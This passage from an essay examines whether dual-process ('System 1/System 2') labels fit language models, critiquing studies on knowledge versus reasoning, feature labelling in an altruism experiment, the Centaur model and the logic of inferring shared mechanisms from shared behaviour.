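Another approach assigns fast thinking to knowledge and slow thinking to reasoning. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions immediately and, separately, with a chain of thought. They treat accuracy on the immediate answers as a measure of knowledge, and the difference between the two accuracies as a measure of reasoning:

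reasoning gain = errors corrected − right answers spoiled

For Phi 14B, reasoning corrected wrong answers on 10.2 percent of all questions and spoiled correct ones on 4.2 percent, a net gain of 6.0 points. For the smallest Qwen model, it corrected 13.8 percent and spoiled 17.7 percent, a net loss of 3.9 points. Averaged over all the models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics but lowered it by 3.0 points in political science.

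These measurements are useful for showing when a chain of thought helps, but they do not separate knowledge from reasoning inside the model, because the definitions treat anything the model does in an immediate answer as knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku's path from Dallas through Texas to Austin would count as knowledge, although it combines two facts. A chain of thought can also help a model recall a fact, which would count as reasoning.

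Yang, Gao and Wu also compared activations under the two instructions in two models. The activations were similar in the lower layers and differed in the higher ones, so they concluded that knowledge lies mainly in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. But the higher layers prepare the next token, so their activations could differ because the two instructions call for different text. An instruction to answer in French instead of English might produce a similar pattern. The researchers did not disable or alter any layers to test whether reasoning depends on the higher ones.

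### When the benchmark supplies the label

A study of generosity has taken the labels furthest into the network. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units of money between itself and a stranger. It gave away an average of 49.1 percent when told it was generous and 22.1 percent when told it was selfish. The researchers selected 2,048 sparse features associated with this difference, then used six benchmarks to label some of them.

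The three System 1 benchmarks test common misconceptions, social stereotypes and the sentiment of film reviews. The three System 2 benchmarks contain school mathematics, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks, and questions that require combining facts. For each feature, the researchers counted the questions on which it was active, S₁ for the System 1 benchmarks and S₂ for the others, out of 90 each. They then calculated

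D = (S₂ − S₁) / (S₂ + S₁)

A feature active on 30 System 1 questions and 60 System 2 questions has a D of 0.33. The researchers discarded rarely active features and ranked the remaining 983. They labelled the bottom third System 1 and the top third System 2.

This procedure would find both systems in any model, because it would label a third of the features System 1 even if every feature were more active on the System 2 benchmarks. The benchmarks also differ in more than how much deliberation they require. A feature for numbers would be active mostly on the mathematics problems, so it would probably be labelled System 2 even if it only recognised numbers.

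The difference in subject matter could explain one of the main results. When the researchers replaced the activity of the System 2 features in the generous condition with their activity in the selfish one, the share given away fell by 10.3 points. The same change to the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point. But the model had to answer with an amount of money, and many of the System 2 features favoured words such as "half" and "equal". Features concerned with amounts should affect such an answer whether or not they take part in deliberation. The System 2 features also tended to be in later layers, closer to the output.

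Replacing both groups together lowered the share by 18.8 points, more than the 11.3-point sum of their separate effects. The two groups therefore depend on each other in this task, which makes them harder to interpret as independent systems.

Researchers disagree on how to classify the benchmarks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use StrategyQA, which asks questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, as a System 2 task. In Ziabari and colleagues' study, it is the common-sense benchmark on which the System 1 model did better than the System 2 model. Reclassifying StrategyQA as a System 1 task could change the labels of some features even though the network stayed the same.

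Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are descriptive and don't establish human-like processes. Their evidence that the features influence generosity doesn't depend on the labels. As part of that evidence, they built a steering vector from the features in both labelled groups, and it also changed behaviour in other economic games. The vector hardly affected answers to three questions from Frederick's reflection test, which they included to check that it didn't simply change numbers. This result also gives no sign that the vector controls deliberation in general.

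The same circularity affects steering vectors. If researchers collect short and long solutions and subtract the average activations for one set from those for the other, they will find a direction that separates the two. They could do the same for formal and informal English, and nobody would conclude that the model has a separate system for each. Even successful steering doesn't show that separate components produce the two styles.

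In a better test, researchers would label the features using one set of tasks and predict their effects on another, while keeping the subject matter the same. Frederick's problems offer suitable pairs, because the bat-and-ball problem tempts people to give a wrong answer while the banana-and-bagel problem doesn't. If disabling the System 2 features harmed only the answers to problems with a trap, the label would be informative about how the features work.

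### System, policy or continuum?

The results leave open whether training gives the model a new system, teaches it a new policy for using old abilities, or shifts it along a continuum from brief to lengthy reasoning.

The case for a new system is the weakest. The response to the backtracking signal in Ward and colleagues' model may be new, but one new response is far less than a system with a general role. Olmo-3-7B matched its trained version on MATH-500 when its answers began with a simple opening such as "Okay". Its weights were unchanged, so whatever produced the better answers was there before reinforcement learning.

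A new policy explains more of the evidence. It would account for the small number of decisive tokens, the greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve, and part of the hybrid's success. Such a policy is not trivial, because knowing when to doubt a calculation and what to try next is a large part of reasoning well. On the AIME problems, most of the gain came from choices after the opening, and the researchers could not reproduce it with simple rules.

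The continuum reading is compatible with a new policy, because a policy can produce more or less checking. The reading also fits single-process accounts, in which deliberate thought differs from intuition only in degree. But the evidence for it comes mainly from average accuracy and the style of the text, and both could vary smoothly even if the model used two mechanisms.

Researchers could test the policy reading by finding the components that reinforcement learning changed most and restoring their original weights. If the model then carried out each step as well as before but no longer checked and backtracked at the right moments, those components would mainly control the use of older skills. If it also became worse at steps that researchers chose for it, training must have improved the skills themselves. Comparisons of base and trained models have so far covered models with at most 32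 billion parameters and mostly mathematics, so the answer could differ for larger models trained for longer on a wider range of problems.

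## What can be inferred from a cognitive analogy?

If a language model behaves like a person, we have reason to suspect that it also works like one, but the behaviour alone doesn't show this, because different mechanisms can produce the same answers and even the same mistakes. What we can infer from an analogy such as "System 1" therefore depends on whether the claim is about what a model does, how it does it, or what parts it has.

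### Three levels of explanation

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed that researchers can study any information-processing system at three levels. The highest, which he called the computational level, concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to AI.

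In one of Marr's examples, a cash register should give the same total whatever order a customer's items go through. This is a law of arithmetic and holds whatever is inside the machine. Suppose a cash register, a customer and Claude 3.5 Haiku all add 36 and 59 and get 95. They have done the same task, but the customer may have carried a 1 into the tens column, while Haiku combines an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit. Systems that share an algorithm can still differ physically. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

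The task a language model was trained on is sometimes enough to explain an error. Language models learn to predict text, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even if its frequency is irrelevant to the question. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4, an older model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 percent of the time when there were 30 and only 17 percent of the time when there were 29. The explanation from training doesn't depend on any particular algorithm, so it doesn't require the wrong answers to come from an intuitive process.

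The claim that people have two types of processing is about algorithms, while the claim that they have two systems is also about the architecture that runs them, which some cognitive scientists treat as a separate level of analysis. Error rates on puzzles measure only how well a person or model does the task, so they are indirect evidence for either claim.

### Two clocks

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that researchers often leave room for a logical fallacy when they compare networks with people. The argument goes as follows:

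1. If a model works the way people do, its behaviour will match theirs.
2. Its behaviour matches theirs.
3. Therefore, it works the way people do.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because something else could explain the match. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. The argument would be valid if the first premise were that any model whose behaviour matches ours works the way we do, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone believes this about something as complex as the brain. For example, when an image classifier calls a panda a gibbon after changes to the picture that no person can see, researchers conclude that the model differs from people in some respect and try to fix it. If they accepted the stronger premise, they would have to conclude that the model's earlier match with human data was an error.

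Guest and Martin illustrate the problem of inferring a shared mechanism from shared behaviour with two mantelpiece clocks, one clockwork and one digital, that look identical and show the same time. Anyone can learn the time from either clock, but opening one won't reveal how the other works. Someone who assumed they worked the same way might wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

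Similarly, even if belief bias in people came from two competing systems, a model's belief bias could still come from overlap between its internal directions for validity and plausibility.

### Can more evidence settle it?

An obvious reply is that science rarely offers proof, and that a match can still make a shared algorithm more probable. In Bayes' rule, the effect of a match depends on how likely it would be under each hypothesis:

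odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the algorithm is shared) / P(match if it is not)

Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 4 that a model shares our algorithm, a probability of 20 percent. If a shared algorithm would produce belief bias 90 percent of the time and other algorithms would do so 60 percent of the time, observing the bias multiplies the odds by 1.5. The probability rises only to 27 percent. A detailed pattern of errors with probabilities of 80 and 10 percent would instead multiply the odds by 8 and raise the probability to 67 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

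The specific errors a model makes are better evidence for or against an algorithm shared with people than its average accuracy is. For example, most of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues tested showed a different form of belief bias from people's, which counts against a shared algorithm.

Guest and Martin warn that putting the argument in terms of probability doesn't automatically make it sound. We can choose the best explanation only if we have good explanations to choose from, and the last term in the formula depends on which rivals we have considered. Flexible models make the choice harder. The psychologist Dominic Massaro complained in 1988 that a single neural network could simulate results that implied mutually exclusive psychological processes. A match is very weak evidence about the underlying process if the network could have matched almost any result.

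Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often the best-fitting model is the right one. They adjusted each of 20 vision models to fit 4.5 million human judgments about which of three pictures is the odd one out. Each model then generated artificial judgments with as much random variation as people's. The researchers fitted all 20 models to each set of artificial judgments and checked which fitted best. The model that had generated the judgments fitted best less than 80 percent of the time, even with millions of judgments. That is far better than the 5 percent expected by chance, but the right model was always among the candidates, which may not be true in research on people. The errors were also systematic, because some models tended to fit best regardless of which model had generated the data.

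Timing is harder to compare because researchers must use substitutes for a model's response time, such as the layer at which its answer stops changing or the length of its chain of thought.

Interventions inside a model are the best evidence about its algorithm because they can show which steps its answer depends on. But researchers can't copy activations from one person's reasoning into another's. To show that a model and people share an algorithm, researchers also need to know which algorithm people use, and psychologists still disagree about that.

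### Competence by other means

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't do things the way humans do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it could compute under ideal conditions. They describe two ways of underestimating competence.

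*Mechanistic chauvinism* is the assumption that a strategy unlike ours can't be general. A model is competent at addition if it has a general method, however strange, rather than just a store of memorised sums. By this standard, Haiku can be competent at addition without carrying the 1, provided its method is general.

The other is *auxiliary oversight*, which means overlooking causes of failure that have nothing to do with the ability in question. Millière and Rathkopf give three kinds:

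- **Irrelevant demands.** A researcher can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is better English. This also tests whether the model can make explicit judgments about grammar. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences is more direct and often gives better results.
- **Too little computation.** An experimental looped model had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few loops it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".
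- **Interference.** Small networks trained on a form of addition developed a general method but still made mistakes on new problems, because answers they had memorised earlier got in the way.

Unequal test conditions can distort comparisons between people and language models. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' input, the models did as well as people or better.

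Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, but they would use these as a guide to what to look for, not as a requirement. This is their reply to the objection that people are the right standard because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They also warn against the reverse error of reading too much into a feature decoded from a network, since the feature sometimes contributes little to what the network does.

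Their argument defends claims about competence, but not claims about shared mechanisms. A difference in mechanism is no objection to the claim that a model can reason, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the model uses Type 2 processing. For example, the looped model's switch from "jars" to "glow sticks" is evidence of competence, but not evidence that a second type of processing corrected an intuition.

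### The Centaur dispute

A recent dispute concerns Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts people's choices well, and in 2025 its developers presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. They also reported that fine-tuning had brought its internal representations closer to human brain activity.

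In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object that this confuses human-like behaviour with human-like mechanisms, a mistake they call the ascription fallacy. Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so its success at matching them is not surprising.

They focus on a game in which players choose one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 percent of the time and to the other planet 30 percent of the time. Players then choose one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Suppose a rocket flies to the planet it visits less often, and the player finds treasure there. A player who just repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while one who thinks about how the game works will take the other rocket, because it usually goes to that planet. People mix the two strategies, and they rely less on the second strategy when another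 task burdens their working memory. The game is therefore a natural way to look for two types of processing.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur 0.96 out of 1 for matching people's behaviour in this game, but only 0.17 for sharing the structure that theories of human learning require. Centaur met one of their four requirements by keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. It failed the other three because it has no human-like limit on memory, doesn't change its weights after each reward, and has no explicit mechanism for working out which rocket is best from where each one usually goes.

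The low structural score is open to question because Da Pelo and colleagues based it on Centaur's design and training rather than on its activations. Centaur might perform some of the missing operations in another way, for example by learning in context instead of changing its weights.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other models could predict people's choices as well as Centaur. They gave five general-purpose models a file about the game's rewards and calculated the average negative logarithm of the probability each model assigned to the human choices. Lower scores are better, and random guessing scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.51, the best general-purpose model scored 0.54, and a psychological model designed for the game scored 0.61. But the file included the rewards available on the current turn, which human players can't see. Without them, the best general-purpose model's score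 worsened to 0.67.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models can match Centaur under equal conditions. It does support the more general point that a model can predict people's choices without sharing the mechanism behind them. A system that can look up where the treasure is doesn't choose the way people do, yet it predicted their choices almost as well as Centaur did.

Centaur's uncertainty about a choice is a good predictor of people's response times, but as Da Pelo and colleagues point out, this is not independent evidence that Centaur and people share a process. Centaur's developers calculated the uncertainty from the model's choice probabilities, which it had learned to match to people's.

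### Sharks and dolphins

Linguists have had a similar argument about what language models can reveal about people. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, compare using language models to learn about people with using aeroplanes to learn how birds fly. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) are more optimistic in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to commentaries on their earlier article urging linguists to take language models seriously.

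The commentator Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything people have ever written. He asked why we should expect to find mechanisms like ours in their brains, even if we could examine them. Sharks and dolphins both catch fish, but sharks detect them by sensing electricity and dolphins by listening for echoes. Two other commentators, Nair and Phillips, accepted that language models help predict which sentences people find difficult, but saw this as separate from explaining the mental steps in understanding them.

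Futrell and Mahowald reply that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks whose brains they could examine. The scientists would have to reconsider what catching prey requires, and might find a more abstract description that fits both animals. Futrell and Mahowald also expect more similarity between models and people than Resnik does, partly because image-recognition networks have turned out to resemble the visual system in some ways. Resnik thinks language differs from vision because it consists of very distinct subproblems, whereas Futrell and Mahowald think people handle sound, grammar and meaning in a more unified way. They concede that similar mechanisms are only a possibility until someone finds them.

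Their reply is a good argument for using models as a source of hypotheses about people, but a weaker one for expecting the same mechanisms, because the sharks would be informative even if they shared only the task with dolphins. Futrell and Mahowald consider interventions inside models the most promising way to find out whether the mechanisms are the same, but warn that an overly flexible method can find structure that isn't there.

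They also argue that a concept can be useful without corresponding to any particular mechanism. Their example, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that people believe the moon is not made of cheese even if the thought has never occurred to them. There may be nothing in their heads that corresponds to this belief, but attributing it to them still helps predict what they will say. "System 1" could be useful in the same way.

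### Four meanings of "the model answered with System 1"

Suppose a model answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, and someone says it answered with System 1. That statement could be a convenient description, a source of predictions, a claim about a shared algorithm, or a claim about a two-part architecture. The table lists these from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence required | Alternatives to exclude |
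|---|---|---|
| Handy description | A definition that researchers can apply consistently | The label is ambiguous or only restates how researchers chose their examples |
| Source of predictions | New results that researchers predicted from the label in advance | Simpler predictors work as well, such as a question's difficulty or how common the answer is in text |
| Shared algorithm | Interventions that reveal the model's steps, and separate evidence that people use the same ones | A different algorithm produces the same answers and errors |
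| Two-part architecture | Two sets of components that each contribute to many tasks and can work without the other | One set of components serves different tasks to different degrees, or there are many narrow circuits |

As a description, the sentence could read, "The model answered '10 cents' immediately, without a chain of thought." This is easy to check and doesn't assume a particular mechanism. It is also clearer than the original, because some researchers would call even an immediate answer System 2. Labeling the answer System 1 would be circular if the only reason were that someone had already classed the bat-and-ball problem as a System 1 task.

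A version that makes predictions could be that the model answered "10 cents" immediately, and that it should do better if it writes out its reasoning or if the problem has no tempting wrong answer. Researchers could test this with new problems, including some like the banana-and-bagel problem. They would have to match the problems for difficulty, since a model might do better on the banana-and-bagel problem only because the arithmetic is easier. Even if both predictions were correct, a single process might explain the results.

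As a claim about a shared algorithm, the sentence could become: "The model subtracted $1.00 from $1.10 and ignored the words 'more than', as people do when they answer '10 cents'." Researchers could test the claim about the model by changing its internal representation of the total from $1.10 to $1.30. If the model subtracts, it should answer "30 cents". If it is repeating "10 cents" from texts about this famous problem, the answer may not change. If it ignores "more than", removing the information carried by those words should make no difference. Testing the claim about people would require separate evidence, perhaps from asking them afterwards what the problem said. Even then, a shared shortcut would not establish Type 1 processing, which must also place little demand on working memory.

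The strongest version could be that the model has one set of components that produces quick answers to many kinds of question and another that can check and replace them, and that "10 cents" came from the first. Disabling the checking components should then leave quick answers intact but make the model worse at correcting them on many unrelated tasks. Disabling the quick-answer components should remove those answers but leave the model able to reason step by step. Even this double dissociation would not be conclusive, because a network without separate modules for two kinds of task can produce one. A model could also have two such parts that work quite differently from anything in people, so calling one of them System 1 in the psychological sense would also require evidence that the model and people share an algorithm.
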